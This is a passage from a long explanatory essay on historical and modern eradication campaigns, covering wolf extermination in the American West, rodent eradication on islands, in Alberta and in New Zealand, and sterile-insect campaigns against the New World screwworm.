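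Ranchers had used strychnine for decades, often by sprinkling it on a carcass or pushing it into bits of meat. The poison is bitter, so many wolves spat it out. Others took too little to die, or so much that they vomited. Bailey recommended sealing a measured dose in a gelatin capsule and hiding it in a lump of beef fat. The hunter wore old gloves to keep his scent off the bait and dropped it along a trail he had made by dragging a bone or a piece of hide.

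Poison had another disadvantage under a bounty. A poisoned wolf usually travelled some distance before it died, and if anyone found it, the skin had spoiled by then. A bounty hunter earned nothing for a wolf he couldn't find, whereas a salaried hunter didn't need to recover the body.

Montana also tried to kill wolves with disease. A 1905 law instructed the state veterinarian, M. E. Knowles, to infect wolves and coyotes with sarcoptic mange, which is caused by a burrowing mite and can make an animal lose its hair and die. In each of eight counties, stockmen were to catch at least six wolves and six coyotes, keep them until they were thoroughly infected, and then release them in six different directions, at least eight miles from where they were held. In 1893, a newspaper had reported a similar plan by a Texas sheep rancher, who had caged ten wolves with a mangy dog.

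Knowles reported "considerable success" in 1913, eight years after the law passed. The federal Bureau of Animal Industry thought the experiment dangerous because the mites might infect livestock. Wallis Huidekoper, a cattleman who had lost many animals to wolves, told Montana's stock growers in 1916 that he could find no authoritative evidence that mange worked. He preferred traps, guns, poison and the destruction of dens.

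Curnow attributes the failure to wolves keeping strangers out of their territory, so that a sick wolf would infect its mate and both would die before passing the mites on. This explanation is not entirely convincing, because members of a pack live close together and mange spreads by contact. A simpler reason may be that Montana released very few animals. The law set aside only $2,500 for the first experiments, and stockmen could claim up to $15 for each animal they caught, kept and released.

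### Hunters on a salary

The Forest Service began employing trappers to kill wolves in national forests in 1905. Some early arrangements combined a wage with a bounty. According to the Lovell Chronicle's *When Wyoming won the wolf war*, two men near Big Piney received $60 a month from the government and could also collect local fees and bounties.

In 1915 Congress authorized the Biological Survey to hire its own hunters. Curnow puts the first appropriation at $125,000. Binus writes that a federal tax on livestock helped pay for the work, and that states and counties matched the money. The war in Europe strengthened the case for the program, because officials regarded the nation's livestock as a vital resource.

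The aim was also changing from control to extermination. Bailey had not expected anyone to exterminate the wolves of the western range in the near future, and had hoped only to keep their numbers low enough to prevent serious losses. Ten years later, A. F. Averill, the Survey's chief inspector for Oregon and Washington, wrote in the *Oregonian* about how to exterminate predators. He argued that bounties were inefficient and that the government should use salaried hunters under federal supervision.

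A hunter on a monthly wage has no reason to spare pups or import wolves from the next state. He also has less reason to quit when wolves become scarce, because he earns the same whether he catches one wolf in a month or ten. His supervisor can send him wherever wolves remain, even if there are too few to attract a bounty hunter. But the supervisor has to check that he is working, and the hunter may lose his job once the wolves are gone. The organisers of the English coypu campaign dealt with the second problem by promising a bonus for early success.

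In the early 1920s, the U.S. Department of Agriculture employed 150 hunters at a modest $75 to $150 a month, from which each man had to feed himself and two to four horses. Their wages so totaled between $135,000 and $270,000 a year. Hunters put out more than 1.2 million poisoned baits in a single year. Two men once laid a 300-mile line of poison in about five weeks, using 20 horses and burros as bait. When they returned to the start, they found 40 dead coyotes at the first two stations.

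The U.S. Department of Agriculture's *Government Hunters Kill Many Predatory Animals* gives the totals for the first six years of the campaign, including animals killed by state employees who worked alongside the federal hunters:

| Animal | Killed, 1915 to 1921 |
|---|---|
| Coyotes | 133,604 |
| Bobcats and lynxes | 17,842 |
| Wolves | 3,630 |
| Mountain lions | 668 |
| Bears | 406 |

These totals cover only animals whose scalps the hunters turned in. The department guessed that poisoned animals, many of which nobody found, might double the totals.

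Kill counts are a poor guide to how close the hunters were to eliminating wolves, because they depend on how many hunters are working and how much land they cover, as well as on how many wolves are left. The hunters killed 1,095 wolves in the first year, 594 in the 1921 fiscal year and more than 600 in another year soon after, but the Survey's force varied between 200 and 500 hunters over those six years. The fall in Montana's bounty payments to zero is better evidence that the wolves had gone, because anyone who killed one there could still claim $15.

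The department also published estimates of the money it was saving. It assumed that a wolf destroyed about $1,000 worth of livestock a year, the same round figure Bailey had worked out from four wolves in New Mexico, and that a coyote destroyed $50 worth. At those rates, the coyotes killed in 1921 would have destroyed $1.2 million worth of stock and the wolves about $600,000. Even if the figure for wolves was right, the Survey could justify most of its budget without them. An agency whose funding depends on such estimates has a reason to choose high ones.

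Western ranchers wanted the work to continue and pressed Congress to fund it. But the Survey, which began in 1885 as a research office, was by the early 1900s also running bird refuges and enforcing wildlife protection laws. Mastroni (2012) argues in *The Conflicted Mission of the United States Bureau of Biological Survey, 1885-1940* that this mix of duties kept it from building dependable alliances. Ranchers liked the predator control but often opposed the refuges, while scientists supported the refuges and by the mid-1920s were openly criticising the predator control.

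It is hard to say how much of the wolf's disappearance was due to the federal hunters. Curnow thinks the wolf problem in Montana was already small by 1916, after more than thirty years of bounties and the arrival of the farmers. The hunters there probably helped mainly by going after the surviving wolves, which ranchers had failed for years to catch.

Some of these animals became famous, including the Custer wolf, which the department credited with killing $25,000 worth of cattle. Another had lost a foot in a trap and afterwards avoided traps and poison. A government hunter moved his bed to a water hole and slept there every night until he shot her within ten feet of it. Few bounties would have covered his time. In Montana, two hunters needed only six days to catch a wolf that had killed calves and ponies around Pryor Creek for six years.

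Wolves had little protection even in national parks. Yellowstone's officials told their employees to kill wolves when they could, after reports that the animals were attacking bison calves and alarming tourists. Most accounts date the last wolf killings in the park to 1926. Curnow writes that killing in the area continued until 1933, when officials considered wolves eradicated, though he thinks a few must have survived in remote places. Montana repealed its general bounty law the same year. By then people had wiped out wolves in nearly all of the American West, although the animals survived in Canada, Alaska and the forests around Lake Superior.

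### Why the coyote survived

The hunters used the same traps and poison on coyotes and killed about 37 of them for every wolf, but the coyote spread. In the nineteenth century it lived mostly on the plains and in the deserts of the West. It now lives in every American state except Hawaii, and in many large cities.

Diet explains part of the difference. Bailey examined wolf droppings at about fifty places around Big Piney and found that nine-tenths consisted mainly or entirely of cattle or horse hair. Wolves that lived on cattle were bound to keep encountering people with rifles. Coyotes kill sheep, but they can also live on mice, rabbits, carrion, fruit and rubbish, so they can live near people without eating their livestock. Wolves also kill coyotes and drive them out of their territories, so when hunters removed the wolves, coyotes lost one of their main enemies.

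Biologists also point to compensatory breeding, in which a culled population makes up some of its losses because the survivors have more food. After a cull, female coyotes can breed younger and have larger litters, and more of the pups survive. Killing a dominant pair may also allow subordinate females to breed.

A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose an area holds 100 coyotes, half of them female. Half the females breed and have five pups each, making 125 pups. About 30 of the pups live to adulthood and replace the 30 adults that die each year, so the population stays at 100. Trappers then kill 50 coyotes, half of them female. If breeding and survival rates did not change, there would still be 50 coyotes a year later. But suppose that with more food, 80 per cent of the females breed, they have six pups each, and half the pups survive. The 25 remaining females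 then raise 60 young. Together with the 35 adults that survive the year, that makes 95 coyotes, 5 per cent fewer than before the trapping.

Compensatory breeding raises the share of the population that hunters must kill each year, but it does not make eradication impossible. If the trappers killed 80 coyotes instead, the 20 survivors would increase to only 38, and a second year of equally heavy trapping would leave about 14.

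The evidence for the basic mechanism is good, and includes the goats of Raoul Island. For coyotes, much of the evidence comes from comparing heavily and lightly trapped areas. Females in heavily trapped areas tend to breed younger and have larger litters, but those areas may also have more food to begin with, and coyotes moving in from elsewhere can restore a population just as quickly. The popular claim that killing coyotes leaves more of them than before has much less support.

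The government's counts are consistent with a coyote population that replaced its losses. Hunters turned in an average of about 22,000 coyote scalps a year between 1915 and 1921. In a year soon afterwards they turned in 27,185, and the department estimated that poison had killed another 50,000. The counts don't prove that coyotes were breeding faster, because more poison and better hunters could also have kept the totals high.

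Compensatory breeding cannot explain the whole difference between wolves and coyotes, because wolves may have the same ability. In many packs only one pair breeds. Curnow cites a study of Isle Royale, an island in Lake Superior, where a large pack with a constant food supply bred only once in three years. A pack like that could presumably raise more pups if it lost some members. Wolf litters were also large, commonly eight or more in Bailey's experience. But there were far fewer wolves than coyotes to begin with. Bailey estimated about one adult to a township, or 36 square miles. Killing the pups in a single den could therefore remove a whole year's young from a large area, however large the litter.

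### Britain and Japan

England removed its wolves much more slowly. Palmer dates the first efforts to the reign of King Edgar (959–975) and the wolf's disappearance to the start of the sixteenth century. In 1281 Edward I ordered a hunter named Peter Corbet to destroy the wolves in five western counties. People also cleared much of the forest where wolves could hide. Wolves probably lasted until the late seventeenth century in Scotland and until the eighteenth in Ireland, where the English authorities offered large bounties in the 1650s. New wolves could not cross the sea to Britain, so hunting could stop once the last one there was gone.

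Japanese farmers had often valued wolves for eating the deer and boar that damaged crops. In the 1870s, however, the government wanted to develop ranching on Hokkaido, Japan's northern island, and hired an American adviser, Edwin Dun, who used strychnine against wolves that were killing horses. The authorities also paid bounties, and the island's wolves were gone by about 1890. On Honshu, the main island, disease and hunting had already reduced a separate population, and the last confirmed specimen dates from 1905. Hokkaido is weak evidence that every country with livestock will independently decide to exterminate its wolves, because the Japanese government learned both ranching and wolf poisoning from an American.

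## Rats and mice: poison, islands and the last survivors

Like coyotes, rats have survived persecution partly because they eat almost anything, breed quickly and live comfortably near people. Yet people have cleared rats from islands about 680 times, nearly always with poison. In cities, where rats do some of their worst damage, authorities rarely try to do more than limit their numbers.

### Why people kill rodents

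Rats eat stored grain and standing crops, damage buildings and spread diseases such as leptospirosis, according to the Government of Alberta's *Rat prevention and control*. The NZ Department of Conservation's *Landowner support key to Predator Free Russell success* (2026) reports that rats in Russell, a small town in northern New Zealand, ruined an $80,000 BMW and flooded a house by chewing through its plumbing.

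On islands, people kill rodents mainly to protect native wildlife. Many island birds evolved without rats and nest where a rat can easily reach their eggs and chicks. *Globally important islands where eradicating invasive mammals will benefit highly threatened vertebrates* (Holmes, Spatz and colleagues, 2019) describes cats and rats as the most damaging introduced species on islands. Islands make up about 5 per cent of the world's land, but 75 per cent of the known extinctions of birds, mammals, amphibians and reptiles since 1500 happened there. Spatz and colleagues put the share at 61 per cent, still far above the islands' share of the land.

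Some birds can be protected without killing every rat. The North Island kōkako, a New Zealand songbird, breeds well if rats leave footprints in fewer than about 5 per cent of the tracking tunnels that rangers set out before the breeding season. The species has recovered from just over 300 breeding pairs to more than 2,000, according to Te Ao Māori News' *Rat-free forest offers rare boost for kōkako north of Rotorua* (2026). But rats return to mainland forest, so people have to keep trapping and poisoning them.

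City authorities are in the same position, with less hope of ever finishing. New York spends $4.7 million a year directly on controlling rats, according to Mousa, in *How Alberta eradicated rats*. A pest-control company estimated in 2023 that the city had about three million, so the budget comes to roughly $1.60 per rat. Rats find food and shelter in nearly every street, and survivors can replace the dead within months. New rats also arrive with freight. An eradication team would need access to every building and sewer, and it could not scatter poison from the air over homes and playgrounds. A large city therefore fails several of Bomford and O'Brien's conditions at once. Chelsea Himsworth, the veterinary pathologist who leads the Vancouver Rat Project, describes rats as "here to stay" in an interview with Fionda (2026), in *Should we learn to co-exist with rats?*

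### How an island eradication works

An uninhabited island removes most of these obstacles. The sea keeps newcomers out, nobody can refuse access, and helicopters can spread poison over the whole island.

Staff first survey the island to learn which rodents live there, which other animals might eat the bait and how quickly the bait disappears. They also look for the season when rats have the least to eat, because a hungry rat is more likely to take a pellet. On cool islands this is usually winter, but tropical islands may have fruit and seeds all year.

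Next, they work out the dose. *Rat eradication comes within a whisker!* (Amos, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) gives the figures for Henderson Island, an uninhabited coral island of 43 square kilometres in the South Pacific. The Royal Society for the Protection of Birds (RSPB), a British charity, tried to clear it of Pacific rats in August 2011. It used brodifacoum, a poison that killed every rat in a later test at 0.2 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. At that dose, 0.016 milligrams would kill an average Henderson rat, which weighs 80 grams. The bait contained 20 milligrams of poison per kilogram, so a rat had to eat only 0.8 grams, or half a pellet.

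The helicopters dropped 75 tonnes of bait, or about 47 million pellets. After the operation failed, the island's rat population recovered to between 50,000 and 100,000. If the island had that many rats before the operation, the RSPB dropped between 470 and 940 pellets per rat. It needed this many because other animals, including hermit crabs, also eat the bait, and because pellets on one side of the island can't kill rats that live on the other.

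Helicopters spread the bait from a bucket slung underneath, with a spinning disc that throws the pellets out to both sides. Pilots follow satellite-guided lines close enough for the strips of bait to overlap. Teams often make a second drop days or weeks later to reach young rats that were still in the nest during the first drop and any adults that missed the bait. According to Spatz and colleagues, aerial spreading, developed in the 1990s, made it possible to treat much larger islands.

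Brodifacoum is an anticoagulant, a poison that stops blood from clotting. The liver needs vitamin K to make several clotting proteins, and the body recycles the vitamin after each use. Brodifacoum blocks the enzyme that recycles it. The rat feels nothing at first, because clotting proteins are still circulating in its blood. When these run out, small injuries no longer seal, and the rat bleeds to death internally, usually three to ten days after eating the bait.

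The delay matters because rats are cautious about unfamiliar food. A rat may eat a little and wait, and if it soon feels ill, it avoids that food afterwards. A rat that survives a small dose of a fast poison such as strychnine may therefore never touch the bait again. Anticoagulants act slowly enough that the rat has usually eaten a fatal dose before it feels any effect. The delay also makes the death slow and probably painful.

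Brodifacoum also kills other animals that eat the pellets or the poisoned rats. Staff can keep vulnerable birds in captivity until the bait has broken down, as the RSPB did with some of Henderson's flightless rails. They can also drop the bait while migratory birds are away. In New Zealand, conservationists have used this side effect to kill stoats, which eat the poisoned rats.

A few surviving rats on a large island are almost impossible to find, so managers then generally wait up to two years for any survivors to breed until there are enough to detect. They declare success only if searches at the end of that time find no sign of rats.

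### How often it works

Spatz and colleagues compiled 1,550 attempts to eradicate rodents, goats, cats and other animals from 998 islands between 1872 and 2019. Each attempt covers one species on one whole island, so clearing an island of rats and cats counts as two. They calculated their success rate of 88 per cent by dividing successes by successes plus failures. They left out 167 cases in which people cleared an island but the animals later returned, reasoning that the operation itself had worked.

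This is a reasonable way to judge a method, but somebody deciding whether to pay for an eradication may care more about whether the island stays clear. The last column of the table gives the figure for that, calculated from the same counts.

| Target | Cleared, no reinvasion | Cleared, then reinvaded | Failed | Success rate in the review | Share that stayed clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rats | 545 | 135 | 74 | 88% | 72% |
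| Mice | 51 | 7 | 19 | 73% | 66% |
| Cats | 80 | 5 | 12 | 87% | 82% |
| All species | 1,081 | 167 | 146 | 88% | 78% |

Rats came back to one in five of the islands that people cleared of them, so reinvasion is a more common problem than failed eradication. Mice are harder to eradicate than rats, perhaps because they travel less, so a smaller gap in the bait can leave some alive.

The true success rate is probably somewhat lower than the review's figure, because people are less likely to report failures. If half of all failures went unreported, the overall rate would fall from 88 to 79 per cent. Most of the islands were uninhabited, and the rate on inhabited ones was lower, at 82 per cent.

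### Sixty rats on Henderson Island

The Henderson operation cost about £1.5 million and at first appeared to have worked. Staff stayed on the island for three months after the drop and saw no rats. In March 2012, seven months after the drop, a visitor saw one.

Three independent reviews found no mistakes in the operation, but could not rule out that rats had arrived by boat or that some of Henderson's rats were resistant to brodifacoum. To test the first explanation, Amos and colleagues compared DNA from Henderson's rats with DNA from rats on other islands, including Pitcairn, the nearest possible source, about 200 kilometres away. The new Henderson rats were descended from the old ones, and were too genetically varied to have come from a few stowaways. To test for resistance, the team caught 58 rats in 2013 and fed most of them measured doses. All 26 that received 0.2 milligrams per kilogram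 or more died. Because these rats were descended from the survivors, they would probably have inherited any resistance, so the test is strong evidence against it.

The researchers then used the DNA to estimate how many rats had survived. When a population shrinks to a few animals, the proportions of genetic variants change by chance, and the fewer the survivors, the bigger the change. Suppose a variant makes up half of all copies of a gene. If N rats survive and breed, they carry 2N copies, and the variant's share typically shifts by about √(0.25/(2N)). That is 16 percentage points for five breeding rats, 5 points for 50 and less than 2 points for 500.

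Amos and colleagues compared variants at 18 places in the DNA of 50 rats caught in 2009 and 83 caught after the drop. The average change between the two groups matched a breeding population of about 50, give or take 30. Because some adults don't breed, the researchers estimated that 60 to 80 rats survived in total. That range is too narrow, because they calculated it as if the breeding population were exactly 50. A breeding population of 20 to 80 gives roughly 27 to 107 survivors.

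Even at the upper end of that range, the poison killed about 99.8 per cent of the rats. If several hundred had survived, that would probably have meant the baiting plan had a serious flaw. With so few, the most likely explanation is that some rats never found a pellet or preferred the fruit and seeds around them. Amos and colleagues recommend developing bait that rats prefer to natural food, and studying when the island's plants fruit. Studying the plants would be of limited help, because the organisers had to decide whether to go ahead months before the drop, when they couldn't know how much natural food there would be.

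Henderson also shows a drawback of poison. Hunters who miss the last few goats can keep looking for them, but if a poison drop fails, the organisers can rarely find the survivors before they breed, and have to pay for the whole operation again.

### Alberta

The Canadian province of Alberta has about five million people and long land borders, yet it has had no established rat population for more than seventy years, mainly because it has stopped rats before they settled.

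Norway rats, the common brown rats of northern cities, reached eastern Canada in about 1775 and spread west. By the 1920s they were crossing Saskatchewan, the province next to Alberta, at about 24 kilometres a year, according to the Government of Alberta's *History of rat control in Alberta*. In 1950 health workers found some on a farm just inside Alberta. The government first worried that the rats would spread plague, which ground squirrels in the area already carried.

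Geography helped a great deal. Norway rats in Canada can't survive the winter away from people and buildings, so mountains, forest and nearly empty prairie blocked every route except the farmland along the eastern border. The province set up a control zone there, 600 kilometres long and 29 kilometres wide, where inspectors checked farms and destroyed any rats they found.

The early work was crude. Between June 1952 and July 1953, a private company blew 63,600 kilograms of arsenic powder under 8,000 buildings. Some residents didn't know it was arsenic, and others were allegedly told that it harmed only rodents. The arsenic kept killing livestock, poultry and pets for at least two to five years. Rats kept crossing the border, and inspectors recorded 573 infestations in 1955. The number fell sharply only after 1959, once the province had trained inspectors and taught farmers to recognise rats.

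The municipalities on the border objected that they were paying to protect everyone else. This was a local version of the problem Barrett described for countries fighting diseases. Alberta solved it by agreeing in 1954 to pay half the cost of each border municipality's inspector, and by 1975 it was paying the full cost. Rats could have sheltered on the Saskatchewan side of Lloydminster, a city that straddles the border, so the two governments agreed to apply Alberta's pest law to the whole city.

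In October 2026 Alberta still had no established breeding population of rats, but most of the rats that reached it came on vehicles, its rat specialist, Karen Wickerson, told O'Donovan (2026) in *How Alberta went "rat free"*. The control zone does little to stop a rat inside a holiday trailer. In September someone found a dead rat near Bowden, a town just over an hour north of Calgary and far from the zone, according to Franklin (2026) in *Dead rat found in Bowden, Alta.; officials call in Rat Patrol*.

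The public made a record 875 reports in 2025, of which officials confirmed 47 as rats, according to Washingtonian (2026). In 2020 there were 481 reports and 26 confirmed rats. Reports and confirmed rats rose by almost the same proportion, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from more rats arriving and how much from more people looking. Officials now confirm only one to five infestations a year in the control zone. But Alberta is a case of complete removal with ongoing effort under the definitions used earlier, because rats could spread through the province as they did through Saskatchewan if the inspections and rapid responses stopped.

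### Predator Free 2050

New Zealand's national programme is more ambitious than Alberta's because it targets animals that settled in the country long ago. By late 2026, it had succeeded only in limited areas.

Russell is close to becoming the first pest-free town on the mainland. About 98 per cent of landowners on its peninsula support the project, so staff have been able to set up 7,500 traps and 10,500 bait stations. They have cleared rats from about 1,000 hectares and possums from 2,000, and have started removing traps in some places. Rats still occasionally arrive by boat or swim in.

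The New Zealand Government is also paying for work in larger places. Its *$10m to accelerate predator free in Auckland Tāmaki Makaurau* (2026) announces five years of funding for the Auckland region, including the first project to eliminate predators from an urban part of the mainland city. The government supports more than 20 other large projects around the country.

On most of the land it treats, however, New Zealand controls predators rather than eradicating them. The Department of Conservation's national programme covers about 1.8 million hectares, or 7 per cent of the country, and returns to each area in rotation. In June 2026 helicopters spread a poison called 1080 over about 74,000 hectares in the north-west of the South Island. Volunteers later checked 1,342 trap boxes in part of the area and found one rat, according to the NZ Department of Conservation's *Clear traplines after successful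 predator control operation* (2026). This was excellent for the birds, but rats will return because there is no sea around the treated land to keep them out.

The largest attempt to solve this problem on the mainland is in South Westland, where teams are trying to keep a huge area free of rats and stoats. The NZ Department of Conservation's *New stoat bait a 30-year journey for predator-free scientist* (2026) reports that they are still struggling with reinvasion. After a trial of the new bait, a poisoned sausage, in Fiordland, researchers found no stoats in the treated area. The bait still needs official approval and may be two or three years from wide use.

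The programme has shown that determined teams can clear a peninsula, but not yet that they can clear a large city or keep pests from crossing a long mainland boundary at a price the country would pay everywhere. The 2050 target looks unlikely to be met unless the methods improve a great deal.

### Using mice to find mice

Poison often fails because a few animals don't find the bait or don't eat it. Genetic biocontrol, the release of animals with altered genes to reduce a wild population, might reach these survivors, because the released males would look for females. *The LAST Mile* (Birand, Hay and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea in a computer model of a 125-hectare island with 11,000 house mice. The model simulated poisoning that killed more than 90 per cent of the mice, followed by the release of modified males, and tracked whether the population died out.

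The researchers compared three modifications. A modified male's daughters die in the first and are sterile in the second. In the third, called Gravid Lethal, his embryos produce a toxin that kills the mother. None of these is a gene drive, which can spread through a population by itself, so managers have to keep releasing modified males.

All three methods could eradicate the mice if managers released enough males in enough places, but Gravid Lethal worked best overall. Female mice often mate with several males. A female that mates with both a modified and a wild male can still produce healthy wild daughters under the first two methods, but under Gravid Lethal she dies before giving birth.

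Success depended heavily on the number of release sites. With only 16 sites, eradication was always unlikely, and releasing more males at each site did not help. With 64 sites, 12 rounds of releases and 20 males per site each time, Gravid Lethal always succeeded.

Monitoring could greatly reduce the number of mice needed. Releasing ten males at each of 64 sites 12 times takes 7,680 mice, nearly as many as the original population. If managers released males only where they had just detected wild mice, successful eradications took about 410 males and a little over two years. This approach failed more often when managers used fewer sites or rounds. It also requires a test that can detect traces of a few wild mice and distinguish them from modified ones, and such tests are at an early stage.

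The larger difficulty is that nobody has made a Gravid Lethal mouse. The model also assumes that females accept modified males as readily as wild ones, which researchers can't check until the animals exist. The island is also small. Henderson is 34 times larger and would need about 2,200 release sites at the same spacing, although fewer might be enough because rats travel further than mice. Aircraft would probably have to deliver the males, because people can hardly walk through the thick vegetation on much of Henderson.

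## Insects and disease carriers: sterile males, insecticides and gene drives

Since the 1950s, entomologists have released sterile male insects to mate with wild females. Their greatest success was against the New World screwworm, a fly whose maggots eat the flesh of living animals. They cleared it from the North American mainland as far south as Panama, but it returned to the United States in 2026.

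### Knipling's arithmetic

In the sterile insect technique, staff rear enormous numbers of a pest, sterilise them, usually with radiation, and release them. A wild female that mates with a sterile male lays eggs that don't hatch. The American entomologist Edward Knipling set out the principle in *Possibilities of Insect Control or Eradication* (1955).

Suppose there are N wild insects and S sterile ones, with the same proportion of males in each group, and that females don't distinguish between them. The chance that a female mates with a fertile male is N/(N + S). Almost every later model of the technique contains this ratio, according to a book that Long (2019) quotes. If the population would otherwise multiply by R each generation, the next generation is

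RN/(1 + S/N)

The population therefore shrinks only if S/N is greater than R − 1. When R is 5, there must be more than four sterile insects for every wild one.

The table starts with a million wild insects and adds nine million sterile ones each generation. The last column shows the same population under an insecticide that kills 90 per cent of each generation before it breeds.

| Generation | Wild insects, sterile releases | Sterile insects per wild one | Wild insects, insecticide |
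|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000,000 | 9 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 500,000 | 18 | 500,000 |
| 2 | about 131,600 | 68 | 250,000 |
| 3 | about 9,500 | 950 | 125,000 |
| 4 | about 50 | 180,000 | 62,500 |
| 5 | none | | 31,250 |

The insecticide and the sterile males both halve the population at first. The insecticide keeps halving it and takes 20 generations to reach the last insect. The sterile males take five, because the same release outnumbers the wild insects by more and more as they become scarce. *Sex or poison?*, a review of genetic pest control, counts this among the method's advantages. Hunting goats, by contrast, gets harder as the goats become scarce.

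The method is weak against a large population. With only 3.5 million sterile insects in the first generation, the wild population would grow to 1.1 million. A second release of the same size would then give a lower ratio of sterile to wild insects, and the population would grow faster still. Campaigns therefore try to reduce the pest population by other means first, or begin after a cold winter has reduced it.

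Real insects can be harder to suppress than the model predicts. Survivors may breed faster when they have less competition, as coyotes do, and factory-reared males may court poorly. Females could also evolve to avoid sterile males. *The sterile insect technique is protected from evolution of mate discrimination* adds this to Knipling's formula by multiplying the number of fertile males by π, the strength of females' preference for them. If every female in the example were twice as likely to choose a given fertile male as a given sterile one, the first generation would fall to about 909,000 instead of 500,000. The population would still collapse, but more slowly. A choosy female gains little once sterile males outnumber fertile ones by a thousand to one, so the preference would have to become common early to save the population.

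### Clearing a continent of screwworms

The screwworm suited the sterile-male method unusually well. A female normally mates only once, so if she mates with a sterile male, she will usually never reproduce. The fly is also scarce for an insect. Mastrangelo and Welch (2012), in *An Overview of the Components of AW-IPM Campaigns*, report that wild populations are thought not to exceed 200 adult females per square kilometre.

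Ranchers had good reason to want the screwworm gone. The female lays up to 450 eggs every three or four days on the edge of a wound. A tick bite or a newborn calf's navel is enough to attract her, and the maggots from a single laying can kill a small animal. The United States recorded 230,000 cases in 1935.

*Eradication of screw-worms through release of sterilized males* (Bushland, Lindquist and Knipling, 1955) reports that Knipling proposed experiments with sterilised male screwworm flies in 1947, when he visited a laboratory in Kerrville, Texas. His colleagues found a dose of X-rays that sterilised the flies but left them able to mate. They released sterile flies on Sanibel, an island just off Florida, where wild numbers fell but fertile flies kept arriving from the mainland. They next chose Curaçao, a Caribbean island about 65 kilometres from Venezuela. Aircraft dropped sterile flies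 there every week in 1954, and the screwworm disappeared within months.

The mainland campaign began in Florida in 1957 and in Texas in 1962. *Deconstructing the eradication of new world screwworm in North America* describes how officials also quarantined infested areas and treated livestock with insecticide. Flies kept crossing from Mexico after 1966, the year news reports usually give for the fly's eradication in the United States. The country recorded about 95,000 cases in 1972, according to The Daily Beast's *Flesh-Eating Parasite Cases Triple in Terrifying Surge*. The last case that began in the American Southwest was in 1982.

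A permanent barrier along the US-Mexico border would have been about 3,000 kilometres long. The land is far narrower in Panama, where a barrier would be cheaper to maintain, so the United States and its partners pushed the fly south through Mexico in the 1980s and Central America in the 1990s. They then released sterile flies continuously near the Colombian border to stop it coming back. *Morphological and Molecular Characterizations of Cochliomyia hominivorax*, a paper on the fly in French Guiana, reports an estimated $1.3 billion a year in savings in the cleared areas.

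This met the earlier definition of complete removal with ongoing effort, because the fly still lived in South America and on several Caribbean islands.

### The screwworm's return

In July 2023 Panama declared an emergency after a surge of screwworm cases in livestock, according to the review *Of cattle and humans*. Within about a year the fly had reached Guatemala, and Mexico began counting cases in November 2024. Vanguardia's *Coahuila se mantiene entre estados con menor incidencia de gusano barrenador* reports that Mexico had recorded 33,901 cases by July 2026, more than a fifth of them in the southern state of Chiapas. The US CDC's page *New World Screwworm Outbreak*, updated in October 2026, lists more than 209,400 cases in animals and 2,850 in people across Mexico and Central America.

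Nobody has shown exactly how the barrier failed. KEDT's *Screwworm cases surpass 190 in U.S. as November infestations surge* (2026) reports that the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization cites increased animal movement, illegal livestock trade, environmental pressures and gaps in surveillance. Smuggled cattle are a plausible reason the screwworm spread so fast, since a truck can carry maggots much further in a day than a fly can travel.

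The governments also had too few sterile flies to respond. A plant in Chiapas could once produce about 500 million a week, but they closed it in the early 2010s, when only the Panama barrier needed supplying. When the screwworm reached Texas, the Panama plant was making 100 million a week. Pushing the screwworm back to Panama would take about 500 million, according to a USDA estimate in Sanchez (2026), *Flesh-eating screwworm reappears in US*.

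The United States Department of Agriculture announced on 3 June that it had found screwworm in a three-week-old calf in Zavala County, Texas (USDA, 2026). Officials set up a 20-kilometre zone around the case, restricted animal movements and released sterile flies from the ground and the air. Sid Miller, the Texas agriculture commissioner, accused the department of relying on "a partial solution that takes years to fully implement" (Vet Times, *USDA screwworm response blasted after Texas case confirmed*, 2026). The Trump administration had earlier cut programmes that monitored and contained the fly in Central America.

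For a while the response seemed to be working. Officials found only four new infestations in August and three in September. By 21 September the total had reached 50 and the state was lifting some restrictions, as KEDT's *New World screwworm cases climb to 50* (2026) reports. Officials then found 36 more in October and 104 in the first 29 days of November, which brought the total to 191 in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona.

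The summer lull may have been due more to the weather. Sonja Swiger, an entomologist at Texas A&M, said in Marfa Public Radio's *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (2026) that South Texas had been too hot and dry for the flies. A hard winter had similarly misled the organisers of the first English coypu campaign.

Bonilla (2026), in *Advierten lento avance contra barrenador*, reports 8,635 screwworm cases in Mexico before a release of sterile flies and 9,499 two months later. The 10 per cent rise suggests that too few flies were released, but it does not prove that they were useless, because cases might have risen faster without them.

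Knipling's threshold explains why a shortage of sterile flies is so damaging. By November the plants in Panama and Mexico were together producing about 200 million sterile flies a week. If officials spread the same number of flies over twice the area, the ratio of sterile to wild flies halves and can fall below the threshold everywhere at once. Concentrating them in a few places and leaving others exposed makes more sense. USDA moved releases towards Arizona and New Mexico while continuing some in Texas. More cases then appeared in South Texas. New Mexico's state veterinarian, Samantha Holeck, told Reuters that much of Mexico had also lacked a solid barrier of sterile flies, according to Infobae's *Una plaga que Estados Unidos erradicó hace 60 años vuelve a instalarse* (2026).

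USDA is building a plant in South Texas, at an estimated cost of $600 million, that should open in April 2027 and eventually make 300 million flies a week. Its cost is less than half of one year's estimated savings from keeping the region clear, so the plant easily passes the cost rule if it works. The department is also testing a genetically modified strain called NovoFly, which produces only males. Females are useless for the programme, so a factory that doesn't raise them could make about twice as many males. *SIT 2.0* describes an earlier strain of this kind, which carries a gene that kills females unless their food contains tetracycline, an antibiotic. Staff can keep a breeding colony of both sexes on the antibiotic and leave it out when they want only males.

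Ranchers disagree about whether to import Mexican cattle in the meantime. The United States had stopped these imports, but USDA's status page of 13 November 2026 lists three border ports that reopened between August and October and a fourth due to open on 30 November. Some ranchers want imports stopped again because Mexico still has more than 1,500 active cases, but USDA has refused.

The American outbreak is much smaller than the one in 1972, and the country will probably eliminate it once the new plant is running. Restoring the barrier in Panama will be harder, since the first campaign took decades to get there from Texas.

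### Fred Soper and the mosquito from Africa

The screwworm does its damage directly, but most campaigns against insects have targeted vectors, which harm people by carrying disease from one host to another. Killing every mosquito would stop malaria, but so would curing the people who carry the parasite or preventing bites.

Fred Soper, an American at the Rockefeller Foundation, preferred to kill every mosquito. In 1930 an entomologist found *Anopheles gambiae*, Africa's most dangerous malaria mosquito, in the Brazilian port of Natal. It had probably crossed the Atlantic on a fast French mail ship from Dakar. It spread along the coast and inland, and in 1938 it caused an epidemic with more than 100,000 cases and perhaps 14,000 deaths.

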